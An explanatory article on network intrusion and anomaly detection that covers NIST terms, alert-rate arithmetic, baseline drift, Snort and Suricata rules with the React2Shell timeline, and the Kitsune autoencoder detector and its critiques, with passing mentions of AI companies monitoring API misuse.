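# Anomaly detection for network attacks and for misuse of AI model APIs

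## How a detector decides that traffic is suspicious

Anomaly detection finds attacks by recording what normal activity looks like and raising an alert when new activity differs enough from it. Network defenders have used it since the 1980s to look for intruders. Companies that sell access to AI models now apply related methods to their customers' requests to look for stolen access keys, fraudulent accounts and attempts to copy a model.

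Anomaly detection is one branch of intrusion detection, the practice of monitoring a computer system or network for signs of a security breach. NIST (2007), the US government's standards institute, defined the basic terms in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalized it, and the 2007 definitions are still usable. An intrusion detection system raises alerts for a person to look at. An intrusion prevention system also tries to stop the attack, for instance by cutting the connection. A false alert wastes an analyst's time, but if a prevention system acts on a false alarm, it can cut off an innocent user.

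### What a sensor can read

Data crosses a network in small units called packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses of the sender and receiver, and a payload, which holds a piece of the content, such as part of a web page. A sensor at the edge of a company's network can copy every packet that passes and search plain-text payloads for suspicious strings. If the payload is encrypted, the sensor can use only the header and the packet's size and timing. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how the spread of encryption has pushed defenders towards flow records.

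A flow is a summary of one network conversation. A router groups packets that share five values (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol) and stores the duration, packet count and byte count. A port is a number that tells a machine which of its services a packet is for, such as web or mail. NetFlow and IPFIX are the usual formats for flow records. Like a line on an itemised phone bill, a flow record shows which two parties communicated and for how long, but not the content.

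Logs are records that programs keep of their own activity, such as login attempts, opened files and changed settings. They can tie an action to a named user account, which a flow record cannot.

An API request is a message that one program sends to another to ask for a service. For a hosted AI model, the request usually contains a prompt and goes to a model endpoint, the network address where the model accepts requests. To a sensor on the customer's own network, the request looks like any other encrypted flow. The AI company decrypts the request on arrival and can read the prompt and the reply, along with the account, the access key, the time and the source address. This is far more information than a network defender usually has, but the company still cannot observe what the customer does with the reply.

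### Signatures, supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors

Suppose a company has a login server, a machine that checks staff passwords. By day it exchanges short messages with office computers, and at night it has almost no traffic. One night at 2 a.m., an intruder starts copying the staff database from the server to an outside address, and by morning the server has sent 40 gigabytes. Whether the company is alerted depends on the kind of detector it runs.

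A signature is a written description of a known attack, which a sensor compares with traffic. The NIST guide gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", both marks of a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", a signature containing the old name no longer matches. The login server's transfer will match a signature if the intruder uses a tool that leaves a recognisable trace or sends the data to an address on a list of known bad ones. If the tool and the address are both new, no signature matches, even though the server has sent 40 gigabytes. An administrator could have written a rule limiting how much the login server may send at night, but someone has to think of such a rule beforehand for every machine.

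A supervised classifier is a model trained on a large number of examples labelled benign or malicious. For network traffic, the examples are flows, and the model learns to predict the label from measurements such as duration, port and byte count. Nobody has to write out the pattern by hand, and the model may catch variants that an exact text match would miss. It flags the login server's transfer if the training data included thefts with similar measurements. If the malicious examples were all password guessing and floods of junk traffic, the model may well label the transfer benign. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) states that such a system can detect only the classes of attack and normal traffic that it models.

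An anomaly detector is a model fitted to normal traffic that scores how far new traffic departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, but it does need a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks according to NIST, to build a baseline, which is the record or model of normal behaviour. For the login server, the baseline might be an average of 200 megabytes sent per night, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of 50 megabytes. A night of 40 gigabytes would then be almost 800 standard deviations above the average. This triggers an alert whatever tool the intruder used, even if the traffic is encrypted, because the detector uses only the byte count.

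Anomaly detectors give vaguer alerts than other detectors. A matching signature identifies the attack, and a classifier can often identify its type, but an anomaly detector shows only that something deviates from its baseline. That baseline is also specific to each network. *SoK* (2022), a review of how detection systems use unlabelled data, points out that behaviour that is anomalous in one network may be normal in another. For example, a file server might routinely send 40 gigabytes every night.

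The idea goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published in 1987 by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. She hypothesized that break-ins and abuse show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit logs. She proposed keeping a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves towards each program, file or device, using measures such as the number of logins or the processor time a session uses. One of her tests computes the mean and standard deviation of past values and treats a new value as abnormal if it falls more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 that is at most 6.25%, or about 23 nights a year for one measure checked nightly on one machine. Most real data would produce far fewer, but false alarms can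 add up across many measures and machines.

### What "machine-learning intrusion detection" usually means

Much of the published work on "machine-learning intrusion detection" uses supervised classifiers, which need labelled attacks, although readers often take the phrase to mean a system that learns what is normal and flags anything new. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* found that different reviews put the same system in different categories, and that several recent ones listed classifiers as anomaly-based even though classifiers are weak at recognising new kinds of traffic. Older papers use the term "misuse detection" for signatures and often for classifiers too, a usage unrelated to the misuse of AI models.

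Different kinds of detector can share an algorithm. The same survey describes an anomaly detector that uses a random forest, a standard classification method, trained only on normal traffic. The model predicts which service a flow belongs to, such as web or mail, and the system raises an alert when the prediction does not match the port the flow used. This counts as anomaly detection because the system models only normal behaviour.

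Supervised methods, such as classifiers, tend to outperform unsupervised ones, which learn without labels, according to *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity* (2025). They also usually raise fewer false alarms on attacks they already cover. But labelled data is hard to obtain. *SoK* explains that collecting malicious samples requires infecting real machines with malware, which puts the network at risk, and that some of an infected machine's traffic is still harmless and should not be labelled malicious. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) cites an estimate that a company can label only 80 malware samples a day, and network traffic is also hard to verify. It would be useful for a company buying a "machine-learning" product to ask where the attacks in its training data came from and when they were collected.

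### Right and wrong alerts

Every decision a detector makes has one of four outcomes.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Traffic is malicious** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed attack |
| **Traffic is benign** | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- True-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious items that the detector flags.
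- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the detector flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the fraction of benign traffic that triggers an alert. Precision, the fraction of alerts that are correct, is closer to what an analyst experiences when working through a queue of them.

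An anomaly detector produces a score, and so do most classifiers. Somebody then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. Take a made-up test with 100 malicious and 100 benign transfers. With a high threshold, the detector might flag 60 of the malicious ones and 1 of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate is 60%, its false-positive rate is 1%, and its precision is 60/61, or about 98%. With a lower threshold, the same detector might flag 95 malicious and 20 benign transfers. It now misses only 5 attacks instead of 40, but the false-positive rate has risen to 20% and precision has fallen to 95/115, or about 83%. (Real traffic contains a far smaller share of attacks than this test, which pushes precision down much further.)

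The model itself is no better or worse at one setting than at the other, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. NIST observes that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which takes more of their analysts' time.

The intruder on the login server can make the theft harder to detect by spreading it over more nights. If the 40 gigabytes are spread evenly over 200 nights, each night carries an extra 200 megabytes, which puts a typical night 4 standard deviations above the average. That would trigger an alert at a threshold of 3 but not at 6. The lower threshold would also trigger alerts on nights when the server sends a large software report or an unusually long log file. Over 400 nights, the extra falls to 2 standard deviations, and a typical night stays below both thresholds.

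### Unusual and malicious are different things

The same 40 gigabytes could instead be the first run of a backup job that the IT department has scheduled to a new cloud storage provider. The flow record can look exactly as it did for the theft, with the same server, hour and volume and an equally unfamiliar outside address. An anomaly detector then gives both transfers the same score, which is correct because they are equally unusual. Only the backup was authorized, but the flow record doesn't show that, so an analyst has to ask. The NIST guide gives a similar example, in which maintenance work moves large files once a month. If the training period misses that day, the next round of maintenance is likely to trigger an alert.

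A detector may miss an intruder who behaves like a legitimate user. For example, an intruder might obtain a clerk's password, log in during office hours, and open thirty customer records a day, about as many as the clerk would. The login is valid and each network flow is ordinary, so there may be no matching signature, no similar labelled example, and no departure from the baseline.

Part of the remedy is to judge flows together rather than one at a time. El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that many detectors still judge each flow separately, although the evidence of a slow theft is spread across many flows, sometimes over days. Over six months, for example, the clerk's account may have opened far more distinct customer files than any colleague's. Combining flows helps only if the attack leaves such a pattern, and a patient thief who copies only the records the clerk would have read anyway leaves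 very little evidence. AI companies face a similar problem with unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs without the owner's permission, because each question can be one that an honest customer might ask.

The difference between unusual and malicious traffic also matters for zero-day attacks, since catching them is the best-known selling point of anomaly detectors. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so it has neither a fix nor a signature. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) examined 42 documented incidents and then two public databases with 380 and 892 records. It found that the novelty lay in the undisclosed flaw, not in how the attackers behaved. It concludes that detecting odd behaviour and detecting zero-day attacks are different tasks, and that researchers who equate them overstate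 their results. One study it discusses reported high zero-day detection rates using simulated zero-day data.

The warning about such claims is sound, but anomaly detectors are still useful against attacks that exploit unknown flaws. An intruder who gets in this way usually wants something once inside, and a detector can catch what the intruder does next if it is unusual. For example, 40 gigabytes leaving a login server at 2 a.m. is equally strange however the intruder got in.

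### Drift

Normal traffic changes over time, for example when staff start working from home, a department adopts a new video tool, or the nightly backup becomes routine. This change, called drift, makes a baseline out of date. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that even subtle shifts in benign traffic can sharply increase false positives in deployed systems.

Some researchers distinguish data drift from concept drift. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), "data drift" means that the same behaviours continue and only their frequency changes, as when a company doubles its staff and everyone logs in as before. "Concept drift" means that the behaviours themselves change, so a pattern that used to indicate an attack may no longer do so. Concept drift is harder to spot because the overall statistics of the traffic can stay the same while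 the detector's dividing line between benign and malicious becomes wrong.

Drift also affects supervised classifiers, and updating them requires newly labelled traffic. An anomaly detector is easier to update because it can be fitted again to recent traffic without labels. The NIST guide distinguishes a static profile, which stays fixed until someone orders a new one and so slowly becomes inaccurate, from a dynamic profile, which adjusts constantly as new events come in. An attacker can exploit a dynamic profile by starting with a small amount of malicious activity and increasing it slowly enough for the profile to absorb it. On the login server, an intruder who sends a few more megabytes each night gradually raises the average, until a volume that would once have set off an alert counts as normal. An intruder who was already active during the training period does not need to build up slowly,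 because the baseline already includes the stolen data.

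## Snort and Suricata: detection by written rules

Snort and Suricata are the best-known programs for detecting network attacks by signature. Both are free and open source, and their signatures are written rules. Cisco owns Snort, and Cisco's research group Talos writes the official rules. The non-profit foundation OISF maintains Suricata, which uses a very similar rule language. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) describe signatures as still part of the foundation of security work, although industry reports were already predicting their end around 2000.

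Most users don't write their own rules. Suricata's guide to its rule language, *Rules Format*, recommends the free collection Emerging Threats Open to people who want to see how rules work.

### One rule, field by field

Rule 2011124 from Emerging Threats detects a possible sign of infection. FTP is an old protocol for transferring files, and an FTP server greets each visitor with a line that starts with the code 220. An ordinary office computer has no reason to send that greeting from an unusual port, so if one does, malware may have set up a file server on it. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, reproduce the April 2016 version of the rule. The table omits most of the port list and a documentation link.

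| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | Action: raise an alert but let the traffic through (`drop` would block it) |
| `ftp` | Protocol: apply the rule only to FTP connections |
| `$HOME_NET ![21,25,110,…]` | Source: a machine on the company's own network, using any port except those listed |
| `-> any any` | Direction and destination: outwards from that machine, to any address and port |
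| `msg:"ET MALWARE Suspicious FTP 220 Banner on Local Port (spaced)"` | The text that the analyst sees |
| `flow:from_server,established,only_stream` | Match only data that the server sends, in an open connection, after reassembly |
| `content:"220 "; depth:4` | The first four bytes must be "220" and a space |
| `content:!"SMTP"; within:20` | "SMTP" must not appear in the next 20 bytes, since mail servers also greet with 220 |
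| `classtype:non-standard-protocol` | A category for sorting alerts |
| `sid:2011124` | The rule's identifier |
| `rev:19` | The revision number |

Each company enters its own addresses under `$HOME_NET`, so the same rule works on different networks.

Revision 19 fixed a false alarm. In April 2016 a user complained that the rule kept raising alerts on port 110, which mail programs use to collect messages. Within two days the maintainers had added 110 to the list of excluded ports. The fix slightly weakens the rule, which no longer matches malware running its file server on port 110. The rule also misses malware that puts "SMTP" in its greeting.

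### From packet to alert

Suppose malware on an office computer has opened an FTP server on port 5000, and the attacker connects to it. The computer replies "220 Welcome", but the greeting crosses the network in two packets, one containing "22" and the other "0 Welcome".

The engine first decodes each packet by reading its headers to get the addresses, ports and protocol. It then reassembles the stream by putting the connection's packets in order and joining their payloads. Without this step, an attacker could evade the rule by splitting the greeting across packets. The engine also converts the content to a standard form, stored in what Suricata calls normalized buffers. This matters most for web traffic, where an attacker can write the same web address in several equivalent ways and a rule can be limited to one part of a request, such as the web address or browser name.

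Checking every condition of tens of thousands of rules would be far too slow, so the engine picks one string from each rule that contains any and searches the data for all of these strings in a single pass. Of these rules, it fully checks only those whose string appears. A long, rare string filters out nearly all traffic, but one as short as "220 " lets more through.

In the full check, the engine tests the remaining conditions of rule 2011124, which must all hold to trigger an alert. The data came from the server, port 5000 is not on the excluded list, the greeting starts with "220 ", and "SMTP" does not follow. Every condition holds, so the engine writes an alert with the rule's message and number, the time and the two addresses.

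Katz and Livshits ran Snort on recorded traffic with rulesets of different sizes and found that, even with the quick search, scanning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

### React2Shell and the wait for a signature

When a vulnerability becomes public, analysts work out what an attacker has to send to trigger it and write a rule to detect that, as Stultz (2024) explains in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*. Some then test the rule for false alarms. The security provider that Vermeer and colleagues studied runs many of its own rules in a test environment first, but puts rules it has bought straight into use.

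Rule writers can have little time before attacks begin, as with React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in software that many websites use to build their pages. An attacker could run code on the server without logging in by sending one specially made web request. According to TrustedSec's *Security Advisory* (2025), the flaw became public on December 3, 2025, with the maximum severity score of 10.0, and several groups linked to China began targeting vulnerable applications within hours. Akamai, which filters web traffic for its customers, deployed its own rule the same day. At 21:30 UTC on December 4, Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that a working exploit was publicly available. About an hour later, at 22:34 UTC, Cisco Talos released Snort rule 65554, listed in its *Talos Rules 2025-12-04* (2025).

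Talos was quick, but its users still had no dedicated rule for most of a day while attacks were under way. A new rule also has to reach the sensors, which may update only once a day.

Many flaws go longer without a rule. Katz and Livshits matched 176 vulnerabilities to Emerging Threats signatures from 2007 to 2016. Many signatures appeared on the day of disclosure, and some earlier, but a significant share took two weeks or more. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 vulnerabilities, of which only 37 ever received a rule in three major public collections. For 33 of these, exploit code was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. These rules search a company's logs rather than its network traffic, so the delay for Snort may differ.

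Some attacks begin before the vulnerability is disclosed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a count of 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited in practice, 97 of them as zero-days. It also cites an older study of 18 zero-days, in which the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. A signature that comes too late for the first victims can therefore still protect many others.

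### What rules do well

An analyst who receives alert 65554 knows which flaw the attacker tried to exploit and can check whether the server runs the affected software and has the fix.

Rules are also easy to test. A defender can replay a recorded attack, then a day of normal traffic, and see which rules match. If a rule raises a false alarm, someone can read the rule and find the condition that caused it, as happened with port 110.

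Finally, defenders can share rules. Fortinet, a security company, pointed its customers to the Emerging Threats rule for React2Shell, and Splunk's *Cisco Secure Firewall* detection searches a company's records for alerts numbered 65554. A baseline, by contrast, is of little use outside its own network. (AI companies share indicators of known actors for much the same reason.)

Rules can stay useful for years. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) studied a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks and investigates alerts. Of 42 incidents at two of its customers, 10 triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One such rule, from 2014, describes the random-looking domain names that the Zeus malware contacts. It detected a different infection that generated domain names in a similar way. Four other incidents triggered only rules that were at most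 a week old.

### Altered attacks and encrypted traffic

The Zeus rule worked on a relative of its target because its pattern was fairly general. Many rules are narrower. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule that matches the text "/login.cgi?cli=" in a web request. An attacker can write "/login.cgi?foo=bar&cli=" instead, which reaches the same weak point but doesn't match. A rule that searches for "/login.cgi?" and "cli=" separately matches both requests.

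*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a trade-off between broad rules, which raise false alarms, and narrow ones, which miss variants. Teuwen and Zambon compared rules for similar threats and found that in three of six groups, rules with more general patterns caused significantly more unnecessary alerts. Rules that list known bad addresses stop working when the attacker moves to a new address.

Two companies that both rely on signatures may detect quite different attacks if they use different rulesets. Vermeer and colleagues cite a comparison of the Snort and Emerging Threats rulesets in which only 1% of rules had matching content conditions. Many companies run several rulesets together.

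Encryption is a harder problem, because if the malware on the office computer encrypts its connection from the first byte, "220 " never appears on the network. A company can decrypt and inspect traffic at its own gateway, but this takes equipment and exposes private communications. Rules can still use what encryption leaves visible, such as the domain name in an unencrypted lookup or the settings a program uses to open an encrypted connection, which work as a rough fingerprint. The experts Teuwen and Zambon interviewed found such fingerprints useful, but it is hard to know how many harmless programs share them.

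### Do rules rarely raise false alarms?

Many people believe that written rules produce few false positives. Stultz writes that well-written rules can have "few or no false positives", and Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026) attributes a low false-positive rate to the specificity of signatures. This is true of many individual rules. In Teuwen and Zambon's main analysis, about 80% of the rules that raised any alerts raised less than one a day.

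Over 390 days, the remaining rules produced about 30 million alerts on the two customers' sensors, or 77,000 a day, while there was only one incident every nine days. Not all of the other alerts were mistakes, because the centre doesn't count a attack as an incident unless some step of it succeeded. The total also includes alerts from rules that the centre had already suppressed. But Vermeer and colleagues found a similar pattern on hundreds of networks. Analysts thought that only 1.2% of 62 million alerts deserved a closer look, and 16% of the resulting investigations were still false positives. More than 80% of the alerts came from 0.5% of the rules.

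In most of these cases the engine has matched the rule correctly, but the pattern is weak evidence of an attack. One Emerging Threats rule matches any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. At the centre, most of its false alarms came from requests to servers that did not run ColdFusion. Another rule matches "Go-http-client", the name that programs written in the Go language give by default when they request a web page. Some malware uses this name, but so do many harmless programs, and just one of these can set off an alert with every request it makes.

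Better rules can remove much of the noise. The ColdFusion rule can raise an alert only if the server's reply shows that it granted access. The Go rule can exclude harmless programs the company is known to use, or raise at most one alert per machine in a given period. Teuwen and Zambon had an analyst rewrite a set of noisy rules along these lines, then ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new versions raised 98% fewer alerts. On a public test dataset, they still detected every successful attack that the old versions had caught, although they no longer reported some failed attempts. This is strong evidence that careless rule design causes much of the noise, but the dataset can't show whether the new rules would miss attacks on a real network.

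Exclusions tend to accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for searching logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that depended on a file's name or location, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% by choosing a suitable filename. So a ruleset can produce fewer alerts partly because it ignores places where an attacker could hide.

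### The Salford comparison

A learned model might catch more new attacks than written rules do and raise fewer false alarms. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning and Signature-Based NIDS* (Wen-Udeoji, Muyeba and Mohammadi, 2025), a University of Salford study, compared Snort with three learned models on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled benign and malicious traffic from a laboratory network. The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

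| | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 25% |
| Snort | 56.21% | 62.5% |

XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, had an accuracy of 82.84%, and a single decision tree reached 80.2%.

The random forest clearly won this test, but the contest was uneven. All three models are supervised classifiers that learned from attacks in the same dataset. Snort's rules came from elsewhere. It is a bit like giving an exam to two students when only one has practised on questions from the same book. A fairer test would train the models on attacks up to a certain date, give Snort the rules available on that date, and then run both on later traffic from a different network. (Laboratory datasets also have flaws of their own, and high scores on them often don't carry over to real networks.)

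Nor does the result show that learned models can catch new kinds of attack, since no anomaly detector took part.

Snort's score also depends heavily on which rules the testers enable and how they configure it. In an older test with default settings, *Performance Comparison of Intrusion Detection Systems and Application of Machine Learning* (2017) reported average false-positive rates of 55.2% for Snort and 74.3% for Suricata. Rates like these would be unworkable on a real network, and so would the random forest's. Even a 25% rate produces 250,000 false alarms per million benign connections.

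### Running rules and learned models together

The Salford researchers see their results as support for hybrid systems, which combine signatures with learned models. *Hybrid IDS Using Signature-Based and Anomaly-Based Detection* (Boutassetta, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, which first checks traffic against signatures, raises an alert for any match, and passes the rest to an anomaly detector. Known attacks thus get a specific alert, and the detector can still flag something like the login server's 40-gigabyte transfer even if no signature matches.

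This design keeps all the false alarms from the rules and adds those from the anomaly detector. If the rules raise 100 false alarms a day and the detector raises 50 on the remaining traffic, analysts have 150 to deal with. Alerting only when both flag the same traffic would reduce that number, but would miss any new attack that matched no rule.

SnortML, a different kind of hybrid that Cisco's Talos launched in March 2024, is a neural network that runs inside Snort 3 alongside the ordinary rules. It first detected only SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request, and Cisco later extended it to other attacks on web applications. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* explains that SnortML's models learn from both malicious and benign traffic, which makes them supervised classifiers. SnortML may therefore recognise an SQL injection that no rule covers,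 but probably not a completely different kind of attack. Cisco's *SnortML* guide warns that SnortML isn't guaranteed to detect every attack and that encrypted web traffic must be decrypted first. SnortML's original rule is on by default only in the "Maximum Detection" policy, so customers using other policies have to enable it.

A learned model can also sort alerts from other detectors. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested such a model at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 known attacks among the alerts with 2 false positives, a precision of 99.7%. That would save analysts a lot of work, but the model cannot find an attack that none of the underlying detectors flagged.

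## Kitsune: a detector that learns one network's normal traffic

Kitsune, an anomaly detector from 2018, models how the devices on one network normally communicate during a short learning period, then scores every later packet by how far it departs from that baseline. It does not use signatures. Kitsune is now a standard point of comparison for newer detectors and had about a thousand citations by 2024, according to Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024) in *Expectations Versus Reality*.

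*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector designed to be small enough for cheap routers. A company with a single sensor at its internet gateway cannot monitor traffic between two machines inside the building. Sensors in the internal routers would cover that traffic, but these routers have little memory, and an hour of traffic can contain millions of packets. Kitsune therefore processes each packet once, as it arrives, and then discards it.

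### From packet to anomaly score

Standard capture software copies each packet and extracts its arrival time, size and addresses. Kitsune does not use the payload, so it can also work on encrypted traffic.

One packet is rarely informative by itself. A request to open a connection may come from an ordinary visitor or be one of millions sent to overload a server. Kitsune therefore describes each packet by statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines.

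Kitsune keeps only a few running totals for each stream of packets, because storing a list of recent packets for every pair of machines would take too much memory. The totals include a weight (roughly, the number of recent packets), the sum of their sizes and the sum of their squared sizes. Before adding a new packet, Kitsune multiplies these totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the number of seconds since the previous packet and λ controls how fast old traffic fades. With λ = 1, the totals halve every second.

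Suppose a camera sends a 100-byte packet and, one second later, a 1,500-byte packet.

| | Weight | Sum of sizes | Mean size (sum / weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 100-byte packet | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| One second later, before the next packet | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| After the 1,500-byte packet | 1.5 | 1,550 | about 1,033 |

The fading mean is higher than the ordinary average of 800 bytes because the newer packet has twice the weight of the older one. The sum of squares fades in the same way, from 10,000 to 5,000, and then the new packet raises it to 2,255,000. This gives a standard deviation of about 660 bytes. If the camera sends nothing for the next ten seconds, the weight falls to about 0.0015, and Kitsune can delete the record to free memory.

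Kitsune computes 23 statistics of this kind, covering packet sizes, packet counts, the gaps between packets, and the relationship between traffic in the two directions. It computes each one at five fading speeds, with half-lives from a fifth of a second to 100 seconds, which makes 115 numbers per packet. The fast-fading statistics react to sudden bursts and the slow-fading ones to longer changes. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) uses 100 of these numbers, without the rest of Kitsune, to look for ransomware that steals data.

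Kitsune next sorts the 115 numbers into groups. During the learning period, it measures which numbers rise and fall together. It builds a tree that joins the most strongly correlated numbers first, then cuts the tree from the top until no group is larger than a limit set by the user, such as ten. Each number belongs to exactly one group, and each group goes to its own autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. Its middle layer is narrower than the input, with about three-quarters as many units in Kitsune, so the network can't simply pass every number through. To make good copies, it has to use regularities in the training data, such as two numbers that always rise together. It then copies similar traffic well but usually makes larger errors on traffic that lacks those regularities.

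The reconstruction error is the size of the difference between the input and the copy. Kitsune uses the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the input numbers and y₁ to yₙ are the copies.

In a made-up example, an autoencoder's four inputs are a camera's packet rate at four of the fading speeds, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In steady traffic the four are almost equal. An input of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) might come out as (0.78, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82), an error of about 0.016. When a flood of packets begins, the fast-fading rates jump while the slow-fading ones lag, so the input might be (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). If the autoencoder outputs 0.5 for all four, the error is 0.4, about 25 times as large.

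Several small autoencoders need much less computation than one large one, because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. One autoencoder with 115 inputs takes about 115² = 13,225 units of work. Twelve autoencoders with ten inputs each, plus a final one with twelve inputs, take about 12 × 10² + 12² = 1,344.

The final autoencoder takes the errors of all the small autoencoders as input and learns, during the learning period, which patterns of errors are normal. For example, some groups may have large errors even in harmless traffic, and the errors of two groups may usually rise together. If only one of the two rises, the final autoencoder reconstructs the pattern poorly. Its own reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score.

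The simplest threshold is the highest of the scores from the learning period. The user can multiply it by a factor greater than one to get fewer alerts. The user can also fit a probability distribution to those scores and raise an alert only for scores that would be very rare under it. After the learning period Kitsune stops updating its model, so it has what NIST calls a static profile, which goes out of date as the network changes.

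### The need for a clean learning period

As with any baseline, an intruder's traffic counts as normal if it is present during the learning period, because the autoencoders learn to copy it. It can also raise the threshold. Suppose harmless traffic never scores above 0.3, but one attack packet scores 2 during the learning period. The simplest rule then sets the threshold at 2, and Kitsune will miss any later attack that scores 1.5, even one of a different kind.

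Mirsky and colleagues consider a clean learning period practical in many networks, such as camera systems. This seems reasonable for newly installed cameras that do only one job, but a clean period is much harder to guarantee in an office with hundreds of laptops. The researchers suggest that Kitsune could skip packets that already score high while learning, or that users could run it alongside Snort or Suricata. Skipping those packets can only work once the model can tell attacks from normal traffic, and it would also leave rare but harmless events out of the baseline.

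Benign traffic can be hard to find even in research data. Hesford and colleagues compared Kitsune and other detectors on several public datasets, some of which had no separate recording of benign traffic. For those, they trained on the first part of the recording, but this often gave poor results.

In the original tests, the learning period lasted 8 to 52 minutes. That may be enough for cameras that stream video all day, but a baseline from 20 minutes of office traffic wouldn't include the nightly backup.

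### The original tests

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on two real networks. One was a video surveillance system with eight cameras at two sites. The other was a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine household devices, including a thermostat, a baby monitor and two doorbells.

The researchers carried out eight attacks on the surveillance network. Two searched for weaknesses, one by scanning the network and the other by sending random commands to the cameras' web servers. Three intercepted traffic, for example to insert a recorded clip into a live video stream. The other three overloaded a camera or the video recorder. On the household network, the researchers infected a security camera with a real sample of Mirai, malware that takes over devices through their default passwords and then searches for more devices to infect.

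Some of these attacks would be hard to describe in a signature. In one attack, the researchers spliced a small computer into a network cable to intercept the traffic. A wiretap like this can leave every packet's content unchanged and only slightly alter the timing.

Kitsune's developers compared it with four other anomaly detectors, all of which used the same 115 statistics. Two, an isolation forest and a Gaussian mixture model, could go over stored traffic many times. The other two, like Kitsune, processed traffic as a stream. The developers also ran Suricata with 13,465 Emerging Threats rules, and concluded from its results that signatures cannot detect new or abstract threats.

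Kitsune beat both streaming methods overall. When the threshold allowed no false positives, it generally detected more than the other anomaly detectors. It balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than the Gaussian mixture model on six of the nine attacks. This was a good result for a method that uses each packet only once.

The researchers also measured detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, counted per packet. A camera that sends 300 packets per second sends about 26 million a day, so this rate would produce about 26,000 false alarms a day from one camera. A usable system would have to combine many of these into a single alert. They chose each threshold to give the desired false-positive rate on the test traffic itself, but someone running a live detector has to choose the threshold in advance.

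Kitsune was fast enough for small hardware. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, it processed about 1,000 packets per second with a single large autoencoder and about 5,400 with 35 small ones. Each camera sent between 195 and 350 packets per second, so one Raspberry Pi running the 35 small autoencoders could have kept up with all eight.

### A packet count does better

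*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compares Kitsune with the boxplot method, a standard way of finding outliers, on Kitsune's own Mirai recording. The paper's version of the boxplot method uses only the number of packets in the last ten seconds.

The method sets its limits using the quartiles of the packet counts in a stretch of clean traffic, which are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the counts lie. It then flags any count that falls below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. For example, if the quartiles were 300 and 400 packets, it would flag any count below 150 or above 550.

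| | Kitsune | Packet count |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 88.2% | 99.6% |
| True-positive rate with no false positives | 87.3% | 99.6% |
| Chance that a random malicious packet scores above a random benign one | 96.8% | 99.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune missed 11.8% of the malicious packets, while the packet count missed only 0.4%.

The recording is a very easy test because the infection changes the packet rate so much that the attack is obvious on a graph. All benign activity also seems to stop when the attack begins, 74 minutes into the recording, although there were a dozen devices on the network. Arp and colleagues suspect that the recording combines traffic captured separately. In a real network, an infection would probably add too little traffic to change the packet rate much.

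They tested only one of the nine recordings, and they do not claim that a packet count would catch Mirai in practice or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. A packet count would probably miss a wiretap that changes the timing of packets but not their number, and Kitsune's statistics on the gaps between packets might well help detect it.

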